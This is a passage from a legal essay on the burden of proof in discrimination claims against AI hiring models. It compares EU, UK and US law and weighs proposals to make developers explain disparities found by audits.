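The directives don't help much if the claimant can't find the initial facts. Galina Meister, a software engineer of Russian origin, applied twice to a German company for the same kind of job. The company rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin and asked to see the file of whoever had got the job.

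In 2012 the European Court held that the directives gave her no right to that information, or even to know whether the company had hired anyone. But it said that a refusal to give any information could be one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination. The national court also had to consider that her qualifications apparently fitted the job and that the company had twice declined to interview her. Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected her claim the next year because it found too little evidence to presume discrimination, even with the refusal.

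Under Meister, an employer's silence can strengthen a case but may not be enough to start one. This would matter a great deal to someone rejected by a screening model, who may have no evidence except a plausible CV and an automated email. European data protection law helps her a little. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the Court held that a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. The explanation might show her why the model scored her badly, but it wouldn't give her the selection rates of other groups.

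Britain kept its version of the rule after leaving the EU. Section 136 of the Equality Act 2010 requires a court to find discrimination if the facts could support that finding "in the absence of any other explanation", unless the respondent shows that it did not discriminate.

Royal Mail v Efobi (2021) was about the first part of that rule. Ike Efobi, a postman born in Nigeria with qualifications in computing, applied for more than 30 technical and management jobs at Royal Mail and got none. Royal Mail called witnesses who knew its recruitment process but none of the managers who had rejected him. Efobi argued that section 136 placed no initial burden on the claimant, because it refers only to whether "there are facts", while the earlier law had required the claimant to prove them.

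The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A claimant must still prove, on the balance of probabilities, facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination. Tribunals may draw common-sense inferences from a witness's absence, but they don't have to. Even if the tribunal had inferred that the successful candidates were of a different race, the Court thought this would not have been enough without evidence of how their qualifications compared with his.

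Royal Mail did not call the managers who rejected Efobi, just as Texas did not call its jury commissioners. But Partida had shown a gap of 29 standard deviations before the State's failure to call them counted against it. Efobi had only his own rejections, which, like Mobley's applications through Workday, are weak evidence of how an employer treats a group.

A British claimant with good statistics is in a much stronger position, as Essop v Home Office (2017) shows. Civil servants had to pass a skills test to qualify for promotion. Ethnic-minority candidates passed at 40% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37% of the rate of younger ones. Each gap had about a 0.1% chance of arising at random, and nobody knew the cause. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain why the test put their groups at a disadvantage. The employer could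 defend itself by justifying the test, or by showing that a particular person had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not finishing it.

This precedent is more useful than Efobi when a screening model is opaque. A claimant who shows that the model selects one group at 40% of another's rate wouldn't have to identify the input responsible. The employer would have to show that using the model is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. An employer that can't explain the gap can still rely on evidence that the scores predict job performance and that no reasonable alternative would do less harm.

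### European liability law

Equality law mostly holds the employer responsible. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would also have helped people sue developers. It covered fault-based claims for compensation, and the Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example.

A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence once the claimant made a plausible case. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached a relevant duty of care. If a claimant proved, for instance, that a developer had failed to meet a legal standard for its training data, and the failure had probably influenced the system's output, the court would also have presumed a causal link between the two. The defendant could have rebutted either presumption.

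A disparity alone would not have triggered either presumption. An applicant who knew only that a screen passed 30% of one group and 18% of another would still have had to prove a fault or make a plausible case for disclosure. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year.

The new Product Liability Directive is law, and it will cover products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a developer can be liable as a manufacturer without being at fault. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive offers several ways around missing evidence:

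- **Disclosure:** if the claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- **Safety rules:** the court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- **Complexity:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court can presume the rest.

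A developer can rebut all of these presumptions. The rule on complexity would suit a dispute over a large neural network well, because the claimant could win without showing how the model reached its decision.

But the directive doesn't cover discrimination. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. Its preamble excludes discrimination and purely financial loss as grounds for liability on their own. An applicant who developed diagnosed depression after being rejected could argue psychological harm, but she would still have to show that the hiring model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people can expect or the law requires. That seems hard to show if the software's only fault was rejecting her unfairly. She would bring her discrimination claim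 under equality law instead, without these presumptions.

### A pay law that joins measurement and burden

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which covers only pay differences between women and men, comes closest to combining an audit with a duty to explain. Employers with at least 100 workers must report the pay gap for each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. The directive gave member states until June 2026 to adopt national laws, and the first reports, from employers with at least 150 workers, are due in June 2027.

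If the average gap in any category is 5% or more, the employer must justify it with objective, gender-neutral criteria or correct it within six months. If it does neither, it must carry out a joint pay assessment with the workers' representatives. A large enough gap therefore creates a duty to explain, which New York City's audit requirement does not. Danfoss's 6.85% gap would have met the threshold if it had appeared within one category.

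The directive also shifts the burden of persuasion in court when an employer hasn't met its transparency duties. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate, unless its breach was minor and clearly unintentional. This gives employers good reason to measure and report. An employer that reports a 5% gap on time doesn't automatically bear this burden, although a worker could use the gap as evidence under the ordinary European rule.

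The directive would apply to an employer that used AI to set pay, but it places no duty on the developer and doesn't cover hiring decisions. A similar law for screening models would also have to deal with more missing data. Employers know what they pay each worker and usually know the worker's sex, but the New York audits often lacked applicants' race.

| Law | Trigger | Burden shifted | Party | Disclosure | Consequence |
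|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Use of a covered hiring tool | None | Employer or employment agency | Published rates and ratios | Fines for a missing audit or notice, none for a bad ratio |
| California regulations | A discrimination claim | No new shift, but testing or its absence is evidence | Employer or its agent | Records kept for four years | Possible liability under state law |
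| New Jersey rules | Disproportionate harm to a group | Proving that the practice is necessary | Employer or other user | No audit, but a defence needs empirical evidence | Liability if the practice is unjustified or a better alternative exists |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | AI with a discriminatory effect | Not specified in the AI amendment | Employer | Notice that AI is in use | Possible liability under state law |
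| EU equality directives | Facts that suggest discrimination | Persuasion | Employer or other respondent | No general right, but refusal may count as evidence | National remedies, such as compensation |
| Britain, Equality Act, section 136 | Facts that would support a finding without an explanation | Persuasion | Employer or other respondent | Tribunals may draw inferences from missing evidence | Respondent loses if it cannot disprove discrimination |
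| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn proposal) | A fault that probably influenced the output | Causation | Developer or user | Court orders for high-risk systems | Never became law |
| Product Liability Directive | Refusal to disclose, a safety breach or excessive difficulty of proof | Defect, causation or both | Manufacturer, including a software developer | Court orders after a plausible claim | Compensation, but not for discrimination itself |
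| Pay Transparency Directive | A 5% pay gap, or a breach of transparency duties | Justifying the gap, or persuasion in court after a breach | Employer | Pay gaps by category of worker | Joint pay assessment, or a finding of discrimination if the employer cannot disprove it |

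## Arguments for and against shifting the burden to developers

No US law makes a developer explain a gap in hiring outcomes simply because an audit has found one. A legislature could create that duty with a short rule:

1. An independent auditor finds that one version of a hiring model has an impact ratio below 0.8 and a gap of more than three standard deviations.
2. The developer has 60 days to explain the gap.
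3. If the developer stays silent or gives an inadequate answer, that failure supports a finding of discrimination.

The screen that passes 30% of group A and 18% of group B would trigger this rule once each group had about 230 applicants. Chance alone would rarely trigger it, so nearly all false alarms would have another innocent cause, such as a real difference in qualifications.

The wording leaves open whether the developer must only produce evidence or must persuade the court, and whether "discrimination" means disparate treatment or disparate impact. An objection that defeats one version of the rule may not apply to another.

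### How far the analogy with Castaneda holds

The presumption in Castaneda rested partly on how much freedom the Hidalgo commissioners had. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that even the district judge who ruled against Partida considered the system "archaic and inefficient". A screening model has no such freedom, but its developers had plenty when they chose what it would predict. In *Testimony of Pauline Kim*, the law professor gave the EEOC the example of a model that favours applicants who are least likely to leave the paid workforce. Choosing that target would screen out many women of childbearing age and people with disabilities who could do the job.

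A fixed rule is easier to investigate than a jury commissioner's judgment. Chien and colleagues describe a case in which the EEOC alleged that recruiting software used by iTutor, an online tutoring company, rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An investigator who finds a rule like that in the code doesn't need to infer discrimination from selection rates.

The commissioners could tell from a surname who was probably Mexican-American, which gave them an opportunity to discriminate. Many models never receive an applicant's race but can still use information correlated with it. *Testimony of Dr. Ifeoma Ajunwa*, also given to the EEOC, describes a tool whose two most relevant variables were the name Jared and having played high-school lacrosse. Most Jareds are white men, and lacrosse is played mainly at schools in affluent, largely white areas. A commissioner who recognised a surname might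 have acted on it deliberately, whereas a model that favours the name Jared may only reflect who was in its training data, so its use of such a proxy is much weaker evidence of intent.

A court could do harm by applying this part of the test to developers unchanged. Developers need to know applicants' groups to test a model, and Kim wants them to use that data for audits. If merely holding the data made a developer look suspicious, the safest choice would be to delete it.

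*Castaneda*'s reasoning about repeated decisions fits a model better than it fit Hidalgo County, because different commissioners drew up the county's lists over the 11 years, while one version of a model produces every score in its sample. But one version's results may be weak evidence about the next version or about a model the developer trains for another client, so the illustrative rule applies to one version at a time.

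#### A state and a private firm

The Equal Protection Clause doesn't bind private vendors, so a legislature would have to impose the duty on them. But the presumption can also apply to private companies. In Teamsters, the Supreme Court put a burden of persuasion on a private trucking company under Title VII.

Consumer-protection law might offer another route. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) compares disparate impact in lending with the federal ban on unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A court can apply this test without deciding whether a software company is an employer or an employer's agent.

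It is uncertain, though, how far laws against unfair practices can be used against discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission first used its power over unfair practices against discrimination in a case against Passport, a group of car dealers. In 2023 a federal court struck down the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's attempt to do something similar through its supervisory manual, and the bureau dropped its appeal in 2025. States have their own laws against unfair or deceptive practices, but some of them exempt whole industries. Parties might also dispute whether a job applicant counts as a consumer.

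The stakes also differ, since Texas risked having to indict Partida again, while a private developer might have to pay damages and lose customers. That is a good reason to require stronger evidence before a court presumes discrimination by a developer, or to make the first penalty milder.

#### What intent could mean

A model has no purposes, so a court would have to look for intent in the company. The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed its civil-service exam above every non-veteran, whatever their scores. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Among the people the state appointed between 1963 and 1973, 54% of the men and 1.8% of the women were veterans.

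The Court upheld the preference. It accepted that the legislature must have known the effect on women, but held that knowledge wasn't enough to show a discriminatory purpose. The decision-maker must have "selected or reaffirmed" a course at least partly "because of" its effects on a group, not merely "in spite of" them.

A developer that keeps selling a model after a bad audit knowingly reaffirms its course. But if it does so because customers are still paying, it is acting in spite of the gap, which isn't intent under Feeney. The Court did say in a footnote that inevitable effects can support "a strong inference" that someone wanted them. But it called such an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and it thought the law's history and legitimate aim outweighed it in that case.

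The evidence would be stronger if the auditor had also found an equally accurate version with half the gap, and the developer had refused to adopt it and given no reason, although switching would have cost almost nothing. The developer could then have had the same revenue with a smaller gap, so the wish for revenue would no longer explain its choice, though inertia still might.

Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan in dissent, cited Castaneda and argued that when a neutral policy's foreseeable impact is so disproportionate, the state should have to show that sex played no part in its choice. His approach is close to the illustrative rule, but the majority rejected it. A developer with an ordinary business purpose on record is in a position closer to that of Massachusetts than to that of Hidalgo County, where nobody had explained how the commissioners chose grand jurors.

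A legislature could avoid this problem by requiring fault instead of purpose. Ajunwa describes law professor Stephanie Bornstein's proposal to hold employers liable for recklessness if they know about the risk of bias, have evidence that it may be affecting their decisions, and don't try to prevent it. In *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, Páez (2021) considers a negligence claim in which the employer would bear the burden of proof. He warns that it is hard to show that a black-box model caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it. Foreseeability is much easier to show after an audit finds a disparity, because the developer then has the figures.

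### What a failure to explain adds to the statistics

Suppose 10% of hiring models are unlawful, meaning that a court that knew all the facts would hold the developer liable. A large gap appears in 80% of the unlawful models and 20% of the lawful ones. Among models with large gaps, developers fail to explain the gap for 90% of the unlawful ones. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 models if developers also fail for 20% of the lawful ones, and if they fail for 70%.

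| Models | Unlawful | Lawful | Share that are unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| With a large gap | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| With an unexplained gap, if 20% of lawful developers fail | 72 | 36 | 67% |
| With an unexplained gap, if 70% of lawful developers fail | 72 | 126 | 36% |

On these numbers, a large gap triples the probability of an unlawful cause to 31%, but a claimant normally has to show more than 50%. A court that ruled against every developer with a large gap would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The gap is a good reason to ask the developer for an explanation, and failure to give one raises the probability above 50%.

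Giving developers the chance to answer also protects most of the innocent ones. If only 20% of lawful developers fail to explain their gaps adequately, 144 lawful developers and eight unlawful ones succeed, so a developer that gives an adequate explanation has about a 5% chance of being unlawful.

#### Production or persuasion

These figures support a burden of production over a burden of persuasion. Suppose the judge remains undecided about 54 of the 152 developers that offer an explanation, 48 of them lawful and six unlawful. If developers only have to produce evidence, these 54 escape liability unless the claimant can prove more, whereas all 54 lose if they have to persuade the judge. The heavier burden therefore makes six more unlawful developers liable, but also 48 lawful ones, and the share of rulings against developers that are correct falls from 67% to 48%.

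Someone might still prefer the heavier burden, either because a wrongly excluded applicant suffers more than a wrongly blamed company or because developers should bear the risk of keeping poor records. Both positions are reasonable, but they are judgments about who should bear a loss and don't make it any more likely that the developer discriminated.

#### Opaque models

A developer's failure to explain a gap is much weaker evidence of discrimination if the technology makes gaps hard to explain. If 70% of lawful developers cannot say why their models produce a gap, an unexplained gap raises the probability of discrimination only to 36%, barely higher than it would be from the gap alone. With the other assumptions unchanged, the probability stays above 50% only if fewer than 40% of lawful developers cannot explain the gap. A presumption of discrimination could therefore be sound for simple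 scoring formulas but not for large neural networks.

One remedy is to accept validation and a proper search for alternatives from a developer who cannot find the cause of a disparity. If most lawful developers can supply these, failure to do so is again evidence of unlawful discrimination.

A legislature could prohibit anyone from selling a hiring model they cannot justify. That may be a sensible policy, but the violation would be selling an unjustified product, and calling it intentional discrimination would be misleading. A suitable penalty might be to suspend sales of that version until the developer has validated it.

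#### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody knows the true rates, and the results depend heavily on them. If only 5% of lawful models had a large gap, the gap alone would raise the probability of an unlawful cause to 64%. If "unlawful" meant deliberate discrimination, only 2% of models had such a cause, and 20% of lawful developers failed to explain a gap, an unexplained gap would raise the probability to only 27%.

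The jury cases may have started from a higher base rate of discrimination. If half of the counties using hand-picked grand juries had discriminated, the same calculation would put the probability of discrimination at 80% after a large gap and 95% after a failure to explain it. Texas's lack of an explanation would then have confirmed what was already likely. The base rate may be much lower for a typical hiring model, so a court would be relying much more heavily on the developer's failure to explain the gap.

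### Access to evidence, cost of proof and incentives to test

The best argument for shifting the burden is that the developer can investigate the model and the applicant usually can't. Kim (2017) writes in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* that to find the source of a bias, a claimant would have to get the model and the training data, trace how the data miners collected the records, work out which populations they sampled, and look for errors among what may be hundreds of thousands of pieces of information. A careful developer should have done most of this before release.

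Many applicants don't know that software rejected them. Katyal quotes a lawyer for women who alleged that Facebook had let employers show job adverts only to men: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

Courts could try to solve the access problem by giving claimants more of the developer's records instead of shifting the burden of proof. That would help, but claimants would still have to pay experts to examine the records. King and Wang (2024) write that claimants appear never to have persuaded a court that a less discriminatory alternative would serve an employer's interest in making valid selections efficiently. Most claimants lack the money, data and expertise to design one. When courts have approved such alternatives, the employer had usually adopted them voluntarily.

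Páez cites figures from selected years between 1983 and 2002, in which disparate-impact claimants succeeded in about 25% of district-court decisions and 19% of appeals. These figures are old and hard to interpret, since strong cases may have settled and some of the others may have deserved to fail, but they are consistent with the complaint that disparate impact is difficult to prove.

Shifting the burden would also give developers more reason to test. Suppose it costs $100,000 to test and repair a model, and losing a case costs $2 million. If an untested model has a 2% chance of leading to a loss, the expected cost is $40,000, so a company that cares only about money will skip the tests. If shifting the burden raises that chance to 20%, the expected cost rises to $400,000 and testing is cheaper.

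Existing penalties can be small for large companies. Meta's settlement over housing adverts included a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. Having to change its advertising system probably mattered more to the company.

### Ajunwa's proposal on missing audits

In *The Paradox of Automation*, Ajunwa (2020) proposes adding a third kind of claim to Title VII, "discrimination per se", alongside disparate treatment and disparate impact. The whole burden of proof would shift to the employer if a claimant identified a sufficiently egregious hiring practice, such as the use of a proxy. Ajunwa explains in her testimony that the employer would answer with the statistical results of its audits.

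Ajunwa draws on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law can count as negligence without further proof. In Osborne v. McMasters (1889), a clerk in a Minnesota drugstore sold poison without the label that state law required, and the customer died after taking it. The court found the defendant liable because the law existed to prevent that kind of injury. Ajunwa applies the same reasoning to audits. If the law required audits, and an employer wilfully failed to audit its hiring system and correct unlawful bias, a court could infer a prima facie intent to discriminate.

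Ajunwa (2021), in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, argues that automated hiring systems should be audited. The Regulatory Review's *Combatting Discrimination in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) summarises her view that audits would hold employers accountable more effectively than workers' lawsuits do. Her proposal would close a loophole in the illustrative rule, which a developer could otherwise avoid by never having an audit.

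The argument is weakest where it infers intent from a missing audit. In Osborne, the missing label proved negligence, which didn't require inferring that the clerk wanted the customer to die. Wilfully refusing an audit is worse than carelessness, since it suggests that the company preferred not to know. But a company may prefer not to know about a gap without wanting one, and intent under Feeney depends on whether it wanted the gap. It would be more accurate to treat a missing audit as a violation with its own penalty, and as a reason to make the company justify the model.

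Ajunwa also answers the objection that nobody could tell in advance which practices were egregious enough. She says courts would have to develop the standard case by case, as they do with any new doctrine. That is true, but it doesn't help a developer that must decide this year whether to release a model. A numerical trigger would be cruder but more predictable.

Her proposal mainly targets employers, but she gives a separate reason for holding hiring platforms responsible. Platforms appear to serve both employers and applicants, but only employers can have them customised. She concludes that platforms owe applicants a duty of care when handling their information.

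### Kim's proposal on validating models

Kim's proposal doesn't depend on intent. Once a claimant shows that a model disadvantages a protected group, the employer would have to prove that the model is valid. The claimant could rely on a disparity in the training data instead of assembling a separate comparison pool. The employer would have to show that errors, unrepresentative samples or mistakes in building the model had not biased the results.

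A correlation with job performance wouldn't be enough to show that a model is "job related." Kim mentions a study in which employees who had installed their own web browser stayed in their jobs longer, and another that linked liking curly fries on Facebook with higher intelligence. The first pattern may reflect some unmeasured trait, and the second may be a coincidence. She argues that if "job related" meant only that a pattern appeared in the data, any model built from patterns would pass automatically.

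*Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes a somewhat different test of validity. The model must reflect the essential functions of the particular job, as identified by an adequate job analysis. The article presents this test as a way to enforce discrimination law without discouraging employers from using machine learning.

Both tests suit opaque models better than a presumption of intent does, because a court can find a model unjustified without deciding what anyone intended. Kim is stricter about models that nobody can interpret, and wouldn't let an employer defend one just by showing that it captures a statistical relationship. That rule might exclude an accurate model that treats applicants more fairly than the recruiters it replaced. Kim accepts that well-designed systems can reduce human bias, so evidence of validity within each group and a documented search for alternatives might be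 a fair compromise.

Her 2017 article puts the burden on employers and sets aside vendor liability. She expects employers who face liability to pressure their vendors. A large retailer can probably do that, but a small business buying a standard product has little leverage. This is the main reason to extend the duty to developers directly.

### False accusations

Even on the more favourable assumptions in the table, 36 of the 108 developers with unexplained gaps have done nothing unlawful. These 36 could lose customers over a publicised accusation before any court ruled. The rule could keep the auditor's notice confidential for the 60 days, and a court could weigh a weak answer with the other evidence rather than treat it as conclusive. The rule could also limit the first consequence to an order to investigate or repair the model and allow damages only if the claimant proves more, which would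 bring the stakes closer to those in Castaneda.

The statistical trigger also misses some unlawful models. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, argue that the four-fifths rule will often flag practices that don't deserve scrutiny and overlook others that do. In the table's first scenario, 20 unlawful models show no large gap and developers explain away the gaps in eight others, so 28 of the 100 escape. The absence of a large gap shouldn't count as proof that a model is lawful.

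The concern about quotas applies here too, though less strongly to a rule that accepts honest explanations.

### Costs for small developers

If an adequate answer costs $150,000, it takes 15% of the annual revenue of a developer that earns $1 million and 0.015% of the revenue of one that earns $1 billion. A strict rule could therefore protect the largest vendors from competition.

It makes more sense to base the duty on how many people a model scores than to exempt companies with few employees, because five people can sell a model that scores a million applicants. The three-standard-deviation threshold already has some of this effect, since a disparity among only a few dozen applicants in each group will rarely reach it.

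Ajunwa suggests the EEOC could build its own auditing software and offer audits as a service. The agency has stopped using disparate impact in its enforcement, so a state regulator is more likely to do this for now. Shared tools would reduce the cost of measuring a disparity, but the developer would still have to explain it.

The deadline could be a bigger problem than the cost. Sixty days is long enough to produce records and retrain a small model, but comparing applicants' scores with their later job performance may take a year. The rule could require developers to hand over existing records within 60 days and allow more time for a new study. A developer that had kept no records would have a weaker claim to an extension.

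### Avoiding audits and protecting self-tests

If audits were voluntary, the illustrative rule could make the problem worse. Developers that expected a large gap would have good reason not to commission an audit, and those that did commission one would mostly be developers that expected a small gap.

The direct solution is to make audits mandatory. But companies can still decide that a law doesn't cover them, as in New York City, so a missing audit also needs a consequence, such as the penalty and shift of burden suggested above. The auditor would also have to be independent. Ajunwa argues that internal audits aren't enough and that the EEOC should conduct audits itself or certify outside auditors.

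Companies may also avoid private testing because a claimant could use the results against them. A privilege for self-testing would let a developer keep such results out of court. Congress gave lenders a limited privilege of this kind in 1996, which applies only if they take corrective action when a test shows a likely violation. Under the implementing rules, it has covered tests that create new information, such as mystery shopping, but not statistical analysis of existing loan files. A privilege with the same limit would not cover most checks of a hiring model, because developers usually run them on data they already have.

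A broader privilege could hide the best evidence of what the developer knew. Mandatory audits would reduce this problem by making the basic selection rates available. The privilege could then cover a developer's private experiments if the developer fixed the problems they revealed. It shouldn't cover the applicants' outcomes, and a developer that cited a test in its defence should have to disclose the whole test.

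Whistleblowers could help if a company hid a bad result or never ran the required audit. They can reveal a test that outsiders don't know exists. Katyal recommends stronger protection for them, along with codes of conduct and published impact statements, because she doubts that government will do enough. But few employees will risk exposing their employer, so whistleblowing can't replace regular audits.

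### Safe harbours

A safe harbour gives a company some protection from liability if it follows specified steps. Colorado's first AI law gave such protection to developers that met its documentation duties. A safe harbour for testing would encourage developers to test, and they would know in advance how much testing was enough.

Kim warned the EEOC that firms may respond to the threat of liability with procedures and checklists that show good faith but do little about the problem, as research found many firms had done with sexual harassment. Kim also warned that a safe harbour based on today's best practices could continue to protect firms that follow them after researchers had found better ones.

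HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* points out that US employment law assesses adverse impact one position at a time. Even a genuine audit can therefore miss adverse impact in a particular position if it reports only an overall average. A safe harbour that accepted the average would protect the developer against the claims that applicants for that position could bring.

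A safer rule would limit the protection to the version, position and period that the auditor tested. The developer could avoid extra penalties, or the presumption that follows from an unexplained gap, but a claimant could still try to prove her case. The protection would end when the developer changed the model or a later audit found a large gap.

Kim herself supports a defence for employers whose whole selection process produced no disparity, even if the model did. The Supreme Court rejected this "bottom-line" defence by five votes to four in Connecticut v. Teal (1982). A written exam had screened out a larger share of Black employees than white employees, but the employer eventually promoted 22.9% of the Black employees who took it and 13.5% of the white ones. The Court held that Title VII protects each person's chance to compete, so the final promotion rates did not help those the exam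 had excluded.

Kim thinks a different answer makes sense for data-driven hiring, where the harm comes from the system as a whole. She also argues that employers who risk liability at every stage will either avoid examining their models or stop using them. Her point about incentives is good. But an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects gains nothing if a recruiter later favours someone else from her group, so the defence might work better as a limit on penalties than as a complete bar to the applicant's claim.

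### Gaming and causes outside the developer's control

Developers can adjust cut-offs and samples to stay within a numerical threshold. Raghavan and Kim also warn that statistical tests create new problems when developers build models to pass them. Suppose 30% of group A pass, but only 180 of 1,000 applicants from group B do. The developer could raise the ratio of pass rates to 0.8 by adding 60 people chosen at random from the 820 whom the model rejected. If the model had wrongly rejected 100 well-qualified people from group B, only about seven of them would be among the 60, and picking people by group would probably be disparate treatment. An auditor should therefore examine how the developer reduced a gap and whether the model became better at finding suitable people.

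Some gaps have causes that no developer can remove. If an employer's unusually high cut-off produced the gap, the developer should be able to leave the dispute by showing that. Unequal schooling is a harder case, but a developer could answer that the gap follows a real difference in a skill the job needs. Neither version of the rule requires developers to make up for unequal schooling.

Causes outside the model can also hide a disparity. Ajunwa and a colleague tried to apply for a part-time job at a large retailer, but the online form wouldn't let them continue unless they promised unlimited availability. That requirement would exclude many family caregivers, most of whom are women. Ajunwa says most hiring systems keep no record of such attempts. An auditor who examined only the applications the model scored would miss the people the form turned away.
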